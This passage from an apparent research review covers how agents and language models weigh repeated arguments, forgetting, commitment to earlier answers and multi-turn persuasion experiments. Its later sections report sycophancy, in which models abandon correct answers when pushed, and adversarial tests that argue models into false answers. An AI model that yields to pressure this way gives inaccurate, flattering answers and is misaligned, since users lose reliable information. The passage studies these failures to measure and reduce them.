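Repetition is easiest to follow in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. Zero is neutral, and independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Yang and colleagues turn a log-odds total $L$ into a stance $S$ between −1 and 1:

$$S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-L}} - 1$$

Suppose a neutral agent gives new evidence a weight of 0.4 and hears an argument of strength 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their rule, the argument is worth 0.28 and raises the agent's stance to 0.14. If the agent hears the argument ten times and adds 0.28 each time, the total is 2.8 and the stance is just over 0.88. Ten unrelated arguments of the same strength would produce the same stance.

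A *novelty weight* is the reduced weight that an agent gives to an argument resembling one it has already heard. If every repeat has a weight of zero, the stance stays at 0.14. If the weight halves at each repeat, the total is 0.28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which never exceeds 0.56, and the stance levels off at 0.27. But if the weight at the *n*th hearing is 1/*n*, the total grows slowly but without limit, so a speaker who repeats the argument enough times eventually persuades the agent.

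| Hearings | Full weight | Counted once | Weight halves each time | Weight 1/k at hearing k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Which column is right depends on why the argument came up again. In Bayesian terms, a message is worth the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of hearing it if the proposition is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the proposition is false. A value of 0.28 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.32. For a second message $m_2$, both probabilities must take the first message $m_1$ into account:

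$$\ell_2 = \ln \frac{P(m_2 \mid m_1, \text{true})}{P(m_2 \mid m_1, \text{false})}$$

A campaigner who repeats a claim whatever the facts has a probability of 1 of repeating it whether it is true or false, so the repeat adds ln 1 = 0 to the log odds. Ten witnesses who reached the claim independently each contribute the full likelihood ratio and together multiply its odds by about 16, even though the transcripts could be identical in the two cases.

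Forgetting limits the damage from counting repeats in full. Suppose each repeat adds 0.28 to the agent's log-odds total. If the agent keeps 70% of its previous total at each message, endless repetition raises the total towards 0.28/(1 − 0.7) = 0.93 and the stance towards 0.44. If it keeps 95%, the limits are 5.6 and 0.99, so a better memory makes an agent that counts repeats in full more vulnerable to repetition.

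Some repeats are also legitimate because they restore what the agent has forgotten. An argument heard $u$ messages ago keeps a fraction $\gamma^u$ of its value, so a repeat with a novelty weight of $1-\gamma^u$ restores exactly the value of one full hearing. This rule still favours persistent speakers. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a counter-argument worth 0.56 and heard once falls to 0.27 after two messages. From then on, an argument half as strong (0.28) outweighs it if it is repeated in every message.

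### New arguments in human groups

Psychologists studied the role of novelty in the 1970s, when they tried to explain why discussion often makes a like-minded group more extreme. According to Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur's *persuasive arguments theory*, people base an opinion on the arguments they know for and against it, and a discussion shifts their opinion when it supplies convincing arguments that are new to them. People who lean the same way may know different arguments for that side, so discussion can give each person new reasons to lean further.

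For example, three agents that each know a different argument worth 0.28 all start with a stance of 0.14. After they share their arguments, each knows all three and has a stance of 0.40. The averaging models in the first section cannot produce this result, because they keep every stance within the initial range.

Now suppose that all three agents know the same argument. Agents that count it once stay at 0.14. Agents that treat each statement of it as new reach 0.40 after hearing the other two, just like the group that learned new arguments. If the agents repeat the same arguments in a second round, the group that learned new arguments stays at 0.40, while the group that treats repetitions as new moves to 0.60. A stance outside the initial range can therefore come from new arguments or from counting old ones more than once.

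*Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) uses the theory to explain how a group can split into increasingly opposed camps when nobody wants to move away from anybody else. In its model, agents exchange arguments mainly with others who hold similar opinions, so each side keeps hearing more reasons for its own view. Bounded-confidence averaging does not explain such a split because its clusters do not grow more extreme. In the paper's simulation of bounded-confidence averaging, a 1% chance of influence from outside an agent's range was enough to make separate clusters converge in the long run. The paper also reports a group-discussion experiment with 96 people, which showed that exchanging arguments can divide a group even when its members have no wish to be different.

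Models of this kind often give an agent a limited list of arguments and compute its opinion from them. Betz (2021), in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, rebuilt two of these models with a language model. His agents skip duplicates when they add arguments to their lists. In the version based on Mäs and Flache, an agent picks a partner with a similar opinion and takes arguments from that partner regardless of content. In the other version, which follows the "coherence-minded" rule of Singer and colleagues (2019), an agent prefers arguments that support its current view, regardless of who holds them.

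A list without duplicates solves the problem of the ten repeats, but the agent also has to decide what to discard when the list is full. Suppose an agent has room for five arguments, each worth 0.28, and holds three for the proposition and two against. It makes room for each new argument by discarding one that contradicts its majority view. A new objection replaces an old one, and the stance stays at 0.14. A new supporting argument also replaces an objection, which raises the stance to 0.40, and a second raises it to 0.60. This agent counts each argument only once and its stance is very persistent, but no number of good objections can change which side it takes.

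A large memory can produce the same rigidity. In one of the models of Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch (2025), in *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance*, an agent consults arguments from a balanced supply, half in favour and half against. It either believes an argument or does not, so a repeat cannot add a second copy. The probability of believing argument $i$ depends on what the agent already believes:

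$$P(\text{believe } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \bar b c_i}}$$

Here $c_i$ is +1 for a supporting argument and −1 for an opposing one, and $\bar b$ is the current balance, to which each believed argument contributes +0.3 or −0.3. The parameter β measures bias towards the agent's own side (it is unrelated to the pseudo-count β of the previous section). Deffuant and colleagues set this bias to 0.5, the average that earlier researchers had estimated from a survey experiment.

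An agent that believes all five supporting arguments in a supply of ten still accepts an opposing argument with probability 0.32. If the supply is a hundred and the agent believes all fifty supporting arguments, it accepts an opposing one only about once in 1,800 consultations. In the simulations, attitudes stayed moderate with ten arguments and became extreme with a hundred. Deffuant and colleagues describe the process as speculative until experiments confirm it. If experiments do, novelty weights cannot keep a biased agent moderate, because distinct arguments are enough to make it extreme.

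### How repetition affects people

People do not reliably discount repeated information. In the *illusory truth effect*, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. University of Surrey's *Are we all being misled?* describes experiments in which participants revised their beliefs after seeing numerical information, and consistently treated repeated figures as new. These may be different errors, since a familiar statement can seem true to someone who has not tried to count evidence.

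The first hearing need not have the largest effect. In the model of Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, a listener averages its opinion with the speaker's and then pulls the result back towards its own:

$$\tilde p_k \;\propto\; \sqrt{p_k\,[\,\epsilon\, p_k + (1-\epsilon)\, q_k\,]}$$

Here $p_k$ and $\tilde p_k$ are the listener's probabilities for option $k$ before and after the message, $q_k$ is the speaker's probability for that option, and ε is the weight the listener gives to its own opinion. Because $p_k$ multiplies everything under the root, the listener largely ignores claims that it considers almost impossible.

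In one example, the listener gives three options probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, while the speaker gives 1%, 1% and 98%. With ε = 0.5, the listener's probability for the speaker's favourite rises from 1% to 9%, 25%, 42% and 57% over four hearings. The third hearing adds the most percentage points. By another measure of distance between opinions, the second hearing has the largest effect (0.157, compared with 0.146 for the first and 0.130 for the third). The first hearing makes the speaker's favourite slightly more plausible to the listener, who then takes the next hearing more seriously. If the two opinions start close together, the first hearing has the largest effect.

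The four hearings add 2.3, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 to the log-odds of the speaker's favourite, so each has less effect than the last on this scale. The percentages accelerate because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability more near 50% than near 1%. A jump in a model's stance at the third repetition therefore does not by itself show that the model gave that repetition more weight.

### Double counting in a network

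Agents in a group may not recognise repetition. An agent tells a neighbour its opinion, the neighbour averages that opinion with its own, and the agent then hears part of its original opinion back as if it were someone else's. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for such repetition *persuasion bias*. They show that it makes a person's influence depend on their connections as well as on the accuracy of their information.

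Repeated DeGroot averaging has this fault. Suppose one central agent gives equal weight to its own opinion and those of nineteen others, while each of the others gives equal weight to its own opinion and the central agent's. All twenty start with equally good information, so each initial opinion should have a weight of 5% in the final consensus, but the central agent's gets 34% and each of the others gets 3.4%. Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people gain influence in this way.

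Unequal weights also waste information. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) treats each agent's initial opinion as the true value plus an independent error with variance $s^2$. If initial opinion $i$ has weight $q_i$ in the consensus, the variance of the consensus is

$$s^2 \sum_i q_i^2$$

Equal weights give $0.05\,s^2$ for twenty agents. The star-shaped group gives $0.14\,s^2$, so it is about as accurate as seven independent opinions. Adding members hardly helps, because the centre's weight approaches one third as the group grows, which keeps a group of any size from being more accurate than nine independent opinions.

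Double counting can also put a group on the wrong side of a question. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models voters who all read the same biased newspaper, each receive a private signal, and then share both on social media. Suppose ten voters pool their information, the newspaper's report is worth +0.28, and each private signal is worth −0.1. Counting the report once gives the correct total, 0.28 − 1.0 = −0.72, and a stance of −0.35. Voters who overlook the report's common origin count it ten times, which gives a total of 2.8 − 1.0 = +1.8 and a stance of +0.72.

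### Whether exact Bayesian reasoning forces agreement

Akbar and colleagues are right that "exact Bayes" forces every population to consensus under their own rule with γ = 1. The claim extends to Bayesian reasoning in general only if we assume that every reported opinion is a new observation of the matter in dispute.

Their own simulations are far from meeting this assumption. The agents discussed whether a fictional town, Aldenvale, should expand its railway or keep its roads. The program gave each speaker the two positions and a verbal description of its current stance, and asked for a comment of one or two sentences. A speaker could invent a reason, but it had no facts about Aldenvale to report.

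The effect appears with only two agents. Both have a prior strength of κ = 16, start at 0.8 and 0.2, and tell each other their current stance in every round, with γ = 1 and $w$ = 1. After ten rounds they are at 0.61 and 0.39. After a hundred rounds they are at 0.505 and 0.495, and each has a total count of 116, as if it had made a hundred observations, although neither has observed anything. If both were Bayesian and knew that the other was only restating an assigned opinion, they would give those statements no weight and stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

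If the agents also have real evidence, each should add the other's evidence once and then stop. Suppose they start at log-odds of +2 and −2 and share evidence worth +0.5. They end at +2.5 and −1.5, and discussing the same evidence again doesn't move either of them. An agent that counts hearsay once can keep disagreeing without forgetting anything.

Bayesian agents converge when they keep receiving independent observations of a fixed fact and agree on what the observations mean, because the evidence eventually outweighs their starting opinions. Robert Aumann also proved in 1976 that two Bayesian agents with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. His theorem does not cover agents given opposed priors by an experimenter.

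Allahverdyan and Galstyan criticise Bayesian updating for a related reason. A listener who keeps applying Bayes' rule to the same unchanged opinion becomes certain, even if the speaker is not, whereas they would expect the listener to approach the speaker's opinion. This objection applies only if the listener treats each statement as new evidence. They also object that a Bayesian listener changes its opinion when it hears someone who already agrees with it, but that change is sometimes correct. If two doctors start from even odds and independently reach 70% from different tests, their combined evidence supports a probability of 84%.

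### The price of a steady belief

Even if every message is an independent signal, a steadier belief takes longer to respond to real change. Consider an agent that keeps a fading average $m$ of the signals $x$ it receives:

$$m_t = \gamma\, m_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, x_t$$

A signal received $k$ messages ago has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. The variance of a sum of independent signals is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. As a share of one signal's variance, the noise in the average is therefore

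$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)^2\gamma^{2k} = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

Now suppose that the truth changes suddenly. After $t$ further messages, signals from before the change still have a total weight of $\gamma^t$. The average has absorbed 90% of the change when $\gamma^t = 0.1$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln \gamma}$$

| γ | Noise variance (one signal = 1) | Messages to absorb 90% of a change |
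|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 229 |

In every row, the noise times the delay is between 1.1 and 1.2. Halving the noise therefore roughly doubles the time the agent needs to notice that it is wrong, and no choice of γ avoids this.

Anchored forgetting, which fades new evidence but not the initial stance, causes a permanent error instead of a delay. With κ = 16, $w$ = 1 and γ = 0.7, the noise variance is 0.005 once the count has levelled off, as low as for the fading average with γ = 0.99. The anchored agent completes 90% of its eventual movement within about six messages, but it moves only 17% of the way towards the new truth, however long the evidence continues. This error is worth accepting only if the starting stance is more trustworthy than the evidence.

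Signals from a common source make the trade-off worse. If every pair of signals has a correlation of $c$, the noise variance becomes

$$c + (1-c)\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

With $c$ = 0.3, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.95 still makes the delay seven times as long but reduces the variance only from 0.42 to 0.32. A longer memory cannot bring the variance below 0.3, because it averages over more copies of the same error.

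### What novelty weights and source records can fix

An agent that recognises repeats can resist them without becoming slow to respond to new arguments. For example, two agents hear the same argument ten times and then a new one, with each argument worth 0.28 at full weight. The first agent counts each distinct argument once, as the program of Yang and colleagues does with near-duplicates, and moves from 0.14 to 0.27 when it hears the new argument. The second resists repetition by giving every message a tenth of its full weight. It is also at 0.14 after the ten repeats, but the new argument moves it only to 0.15.

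The first agent's advantage depends on recognising repeats correctly, and similar wording is an unreliable sign of repetition. Ten rewordings of one argument may be counted as ten arguments. "Turnout rose by 2%" and "turnout rose by 20%" are worded almost identically but are very different evidence. Ten arguments with no words in common may all rest on one survey, and if the survey is wrong, they all fail.

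The opposite error is to undercount independent confirmation. If ten laboratories separately obtain the same result, and each result is worth 0.28, the correct stance is just over 0.88, but an agent that counts the result once stays at 0.14. Ten laboratory reports can look very much like ten copies of one press release, so an agent that has only the text cannot tell them apart.

A record of where each report came from allows intermediate answers. For normally distributed errors with a correlation of $c$ between any two sources, $m$ agreeing reports are worth as much as

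$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

independent ones. Ten reports count as ten if $c$ = 0, as 1.8 if $c$ = 0.5, and as one if $c$ = 1, which gives stances of 0.89, 0.25 and 0.14. With $c$ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of reports is worth no more than two. The rule that halves an argument's weight at each repeat has the same ceiling, so it is a reasonable approximation for sources that are partly independent.

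In practice, an agent rarely knows $c$. Two agents with different names may run on the same language model and share its mistakes. An agent may also have met an argument during training, so the first time it hears the argument in the discussion is already a repeat, and a log of the discussion would not show this. A record of who read whom also does not establish who influenced whom. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* distinguishes the exposure that a network makes visible from *realized influence*, which is how much each source actually shapes another agent's beliefs.

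Some repeats also carry information about the speaker. Suppose an expert hears a serious objection to her claim, considers it and repeats the claim. If she would do this 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, the repetition adds ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 to the log-odds that she is right, more than the original argument did. The same sentence from a campaigner who never listens to objections adds nothing. A filter that compares only the wording would discard both repeats.

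## Experiments on how single models weigh old and new evidence

The update rules in the previous two sections take the value of each message as given. People disagree, however, about how much weight an argument about a topic like compulsory voting deserves. Researchers who study how a model weighs old evidence against new therefore often use games of chance, such as coin flips or die rolls, where probability theory gives the right answer after every observation.

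### Fitting a forgetting factor

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed small open-weight models a list of coin flips that grew to 100, and recorded the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. The coin had a 75% chance of landing heads for the first 50 flips and a 75% chance of landing tails for the last 50. Ten flips after the switch, a learner with perfect memory would on average still put heads at 66%, while one that keeps 90% of its evidence at each flip would put it at 42%. Perfect memory did not explain the models' predictions. Total forgetting, in which the learner's starting counts fade along with the data, fit them much better, and in some cases almost perfectly.

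All the models leaned towards heads before they saw any coin flips. Models without instruction tuning (further training in following requests) gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. As few as three example flips improved their predictions considerably.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar method with 100 rolls of a biased die whose most likely face changed at roll 51. In another task, they drew observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and changed its mean from 2 to −2 at the same step. Only the observations revealed the change. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. At each step, they gave the model all earlier observations and converted its scores for the possible next outcomes into probabilities.

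They then looked for the forgetting factor γ that brought a Bayesian filter closest to the model. Their measure of distance was the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for outcome $i$ and $q_i$ is the filter's. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every outcome. If the model puts heads at 70%, the divergence is 0.02 when the filter puts heads at 60% and 0.34 when the filter puts heads at 30%. Zhang and colleagues added up the divergences over all 100 steps and chose the γ that gave the smallest total.

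The best value was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and lower in the instruction-tuned versions, the kind developers normally use for agents. Zhang and colleagues give the values only in a chart. Their abstract also mentions a simulated agent task, but the paper reports no results for one.

A γ below 1 may be appropriate in these tasks because the source changes. The search allowed no value above 1 and had no setting for a model that gives its earliest evidence the most weight. γ was the only adjustable quantity, so its value may also reflect other differences between model and filter, such as overconfidence. In *BayesBench* (2026), which gave models one flip per turn for 100 turns, smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

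Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models update in a principled way, because the divergence between each model and its best filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. The rest of the error is the divergence between the filter and the truth, which is large whatever the model does, because any learner is badly wrong just after an unannounced change. The small percentage therefore does not establish that the filter closely fits the model.

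Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting as a Feature*, propose the same filter and argue that forgetting helps models adapt, as it helps people. They also claim in the abstract that models and humans forget at similar rates, but the paper reports no fitted forgetting factor and no human data to support this. The experiments test a different method, which makes a model re-examine its reasoning when its confidence drops. This method raised Llama-3 70B's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 80.4% to 84.6%.

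### Whether attention causes the forgetting

A language model draws on its context through *attention*. At each position, it scores the earlier positions and takes more information from those with high scores. Evidence would lose influence if its scores fell as the text grew longer. Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the size of attention scores matters. In their introduction, they describe the quality of inference as decoupled from it. In their results, they report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past rolls and divergence from the fitted filter, and on that basis call attention a primary influence on the quality of inference. Gupta and colleagues found that the size of attention scores had a negligible effect.

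The correlation comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the die task. It does not show a cause, because attention to past rolls and closeness to the filter could both rise as the list gets longer. The reported p-value is tiny, but successive steps share almost their entire history, so they are far from independent.

A better test is to change what the model can attend to. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 coin flips and prevented all text after the record from attending to the first 48. The model's prediction kept only 34% of its dependence on the record, and the record's weight against new flips fell by a similar share. The 34% is close to the quarter of the flips that remained visible, so the hidden flips had left little trace elsewhere, even though the model could attend to them when it processed the visible ones. The model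 therefore needs access to old evidence each time it answers. It is still unknown whether gradually falling attention scores cause gradual forgetting.

### Models that favour early evidence

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had humans and models try four buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then name the biased one. The biased button produced red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The researchers fitted a memory parameter to each player's choices that can detect stubbornness as well as forgetting. At zero, every round has equal weight. At +0.2, evidence fades as it does with γ = 0.82, so after ten rounds the first round has about 17% of the weight of the last. At −0.2, the tenth round has about 17% of the weight of the first.

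Successful players had parameter values near zero. Some weaker models were forgetful and others stubborn, although the parameter means little for a model that chooses almost at random. Extended reasoning usually moved a model's value closer to zero. With extended reasoning, the models' success rate was on average 40 percentage points higher in 15-round games than in two-round games. Models that had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) gained only about 3 points from the extra evidence.

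In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and button A afterwards. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length, its internal activations moved to the region associated with A by round 14. When it reasoned little, they stayed near the region for C throughout. This is only a correlation in a single example, but it matches the persistent memory that the researchers inferred by fitting the model's low-effort choices.

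In other tasks, models give far more weight to new evidence than to old. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that when GPT and Gemini models chose repeatedly between options, their choices followed the outcome of the previous trial and almost ignored earlier ones. People took more of the earlier trials into account.

Position can affect a model's predictions even when the text has no meaning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) used prompts that repeat one token among random ones and end with that token. Models gave the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences different probabilities depending on their position, and the preferred position differed between models. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found that position preferences in multilingual models depend mostly on the model and less on the language of the text. A result about recency in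 Llama is therefore weak evidence about Qwen or GPT.

### How much 64 observations count

The experiment with a changing coin does not show whether a model forgets earlier flips or correctly infers that the coin has changed. Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by labelling the new flips as observations of the same coin. They also measured how firmly a model held its prediction, since a model can make the same prediction after two flips or after 40.

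They gave models different sets of old evidence, added 16 new flips, and calculated what the old evidence was worth in new flips:

$$\text{worth} = 16 \times \frac{\text{dependence of the answer on the old proportion of heads}}{\text{dependence of the answer on the new proportion of heads}}$$

An ideal learner gives 64 old coin flips the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists the outcomes or summarises them as counts. Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a list of 64 old flips carried the weight of between 20 and 53 new ones, and a summary carried the weight of between 9 and 151. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for four of the models, which estimated either the number of heads in the next 100 flips or the probability of heads on the next flip.

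| Model | List, next 100 flips | Summary, next 100 flips | List, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The low value of listed flips is consistent with forgetting. When the researchers read Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for the next outcome directly, a list of 64 flips was worth 17, and longer lists added little beyond 32 flips. Total forgetting with γ = 0.962 would make 32 flips worth 13 and 64 flips worth 17, with a ceiling of 19. (This γ is a conversion from the definitions; Li and colleagues did not fit one.)

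However, forgetting does not explain why accurate counts in the summaries carried twice the weight of the evidence they summarized. It also does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B ignored the 16 new flips when they continued the old list on the same line, even though they were the most recent evidence in the text.

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of evidence and instead estimate its weight from the text each time they answer. A test in which three Qwen models reasoned in writing before answering supports this. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new flips and worked from the total. They then gave lists and summaries of 64 flips the weight of between 58 and 67 flips. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

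The models in this study are also closer to the newest commercial models than those in the other tests. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 55 to 73% of the weight of the matching list, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 valued both at close to 64. The researchers saw only the models' replies, so they could not tell whether the correct weighting came from hidden reasoning. If summarizing evidence changes its weight, an agent whose memory consists of summaries, like some in Chuang and colleagues' experiments, could become more or less stubborn even when every summary is accurate.

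The models treated instructions differently from evidence. When the prompt told them to assume a certain probability of heads, none revised it after seeing new flips if the question was about the next 100 flips, but four did if it was about the next flip. Models may treat an opinion assigned through a persona the same way.

Researchers can also insert a prediction into a model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, an inserted prediction survived a neutral passage, but 16 new flips removed at least three quarters of it, compared with a little under 60% of a prediction based on a real list of 16 flips. In Qwen3.8-27B, the inserted prediction lasted about as well as one based on evidence. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a model's current output alone whether an inserted belief will persist.

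### Commitment to a first answer

An agent in a discussion can usually see what it said earlier, and this changes how it responds to new information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two figures for a city's latitude. They then gave each model advice from a fictitious second model, along with that second model's stated accuracy. When the answering model made its final choice, it saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. In both cases, the researchers measured its confidence from the answer probabilities.

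Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the model got no new information, seeing its first answer raised its confidence, and it never changed its mind. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers. These models are older, but Qian found a similar effect in Qwen3.8-27B.

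Simple copying does not explain the result. In an easy task, in which the model had to pick the even number from a pair, it changed its answer in only 8.8% of cases when it saw its real first answer, but in 74.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with the wrong one. The effect of seeing the first answer also depended on its source. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, the rate of change was about the same whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

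The models were also too sensitive to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues found that, with the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average, but only about 10% too strongly to supporting advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser with an accuracy of 70% chooses the other option. The odds in favour of the first answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, or 63% confidence. A reaction 2.58 times too large would lower confidence to about 37% and reverse the model's choice. Even an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, overturned about half of the answers that the model had held with 77% confidence.

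The correct reaction may be even smaller, because the Bayesian calculation treats the adviser's opinion as independent evidence. The prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, so the two models might share mistakes.

Recency is thus most visible when a model reads a stream of outcomes and answers immediately, without having given an earlier answer. Commitment appears when the context contains an answer that the prompt identifies as the model's own. A debating agent often reads new messages in sequence with its earlier posts still in view, so both effects can apply. How readily it changes its position could depend on whether the program includes its last answer in the prompt.

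### From dice to arguments

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer science, trivia and arithmetic questions and state their confidence, either without evidence or after reading a correct, altered or irrelevant passage. On the science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 92.5% without evidence, 98.6% with a correct passage and 87.5% with a passage rewritten to conflict with it. When the prompt contained the full correct passage plus contradictions of half its sentences, confidence was 97.7%, almost as high as with the correct passage alone. A passage about a different question lowered confidence to 86.1%, although it should have had no effect.

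Misleading evidence sometimes made a model more confident. On the arithmetic problems, it raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74 to 93%, while accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3%. The confidence figures are for whichever answer the model gave, so they do not track belief in one fixed claim. A model that trusted a false passage and adopted its conclusion could reasonably become more confident. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the model's confidence in its original choice, even after it had switched.

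Games of chance avoid such difficulties because every outcome is independent and has a known value, but this also limits what they can show about persuasion. An argument may repeat an earlier one, its value depends partly on who makes it, and the model may have a view on the subject from training. Arguments are also much longer than die rolls, so a forgetting factor measured per roll cannot be applied per argument. Finally, the tasks in Gupta et al. and Zhang et al. reward forgetting because the source changes halfway through, whereas in most debates the facts stay the same throughout.

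The results give some reason to doubt that a model answering without written reasoning will keep track of how much evidence it has read, since many models fail to do this even with coin flips. Even without knowing the correct answer, researchers could test for order effects in arguments by giving two fresh copies of a model the same arguments in opposite orders, repeating this enough times to average out random variation, and comparing the final stances. A consistent difference would show that the order had changed the outcome, but not which stance the arguments justified.

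## Experiments that press a single model over many turns

Unlike experiments with coin flips and die rolls, persuasion experiments include a speaker who wants the model to change its mind. Researchers ask the model a question, argue against its answer for several turns, and ask again. Many use questions with a known answer, so they can tell a harmful change of mind from a useful one.

### Early tests of resistance

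The early tests measured only harmful changes. In *The Earth is Flat because...* (2024), Xu and colleagues had an adversary argue for false answers to questions from public question sets over several rounds, and counted how often the model adopted them. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal ran this test on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. They used logical arguments, which are generally the most effective kind, and the model adopted the false answer in 60.8% of cases, averaged over four question sets.

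A test that Laban and colleagues published in 2023 has the researcher reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to a model's answer and then ask for a final answer. On 1,000 trivia questions, this lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. Because the reply gives no reason and names no alternative, the drop is a plain case of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy.

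Neither test checks whether a model can accept a correction. A model that never changed an answer would appear perfectly stable on both, even if many of its answers were wrong.

### Why one flip rate is not enough

Suppose a model answers four questions, two correctly and two incorrectly. A persuader then argues for a wrong answer to the two it got right and for the right answer to the two it got wrong. The table shows the outcome for four imaginary models.

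| Question | First answer | Persuader argues for | Never moves | Always yields | Yields half the time | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | a wrong answer | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | a wrong answer | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | the right answer | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | the right answer | wrong | right | wrong | right |
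| Answers changed | | | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Right answers lost | | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Wrong answers repaired | | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Right at the end | | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The share of changed answers, or *flip rate*, is 50% for both of the last two models, although one judges every message correctly and the other gives in regardless of what the message says. If a test uses only questions 1 and 2, the model that never changes its answers gets the same perfect score as the model with perfect judgement. The first three models all finish with two right answers, so final accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

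Experiments need to measure both the share of right answers a model loses to bad persuasion and the share of wrong answers it corrects after good persuasion. A model that treats all messages alike can lower the first share only by lowering the second, much as the averaging rules gain steadiness only by losing speed. The second share minus the first, called the *gap* below, is a simple measure of judgement. It is zero for the first three models and 100 points for the last.

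### DuET-PD: right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) built a test around these two shares called DuET-PD (Dual Evaluation for Trust in Persuasive Dialogues). Its 2,246 multiple-choice questions come from two public collections, MMLU-Pro and SALAD-Bench. MMLU-Pro covers professional knowledge in fields such as law, physics and health. SALAD-Bench covers safety, and the right answer is the one that avoids harm. They tested models on half of the questions (650 on knowledge and 472 on safety) and kept the other half for training.

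Each model first answered every question. If its answer was right, a persuader argued for the wrong option that GPT-4o mini had picked as the most plausible. If its answer was wrong, the persuader argued for the right one. Persuasion lasted three turns, and after each turn the researchers asked the question again but kept this check out of the conversation history. Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick more firmly to earlier answers they can see, so including the checks might have made the models more persistent.

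The researchers repeated the procedure with seven kinds of message. All of them began by asserting that the persuader's favoured answer was correct. One kind contained only this assertion. The other six added an appeal to logic, evidence, experts, authorities, hope or fear, with new text at each turn. The table gives the results after three turns, averaged over the seven kinds.

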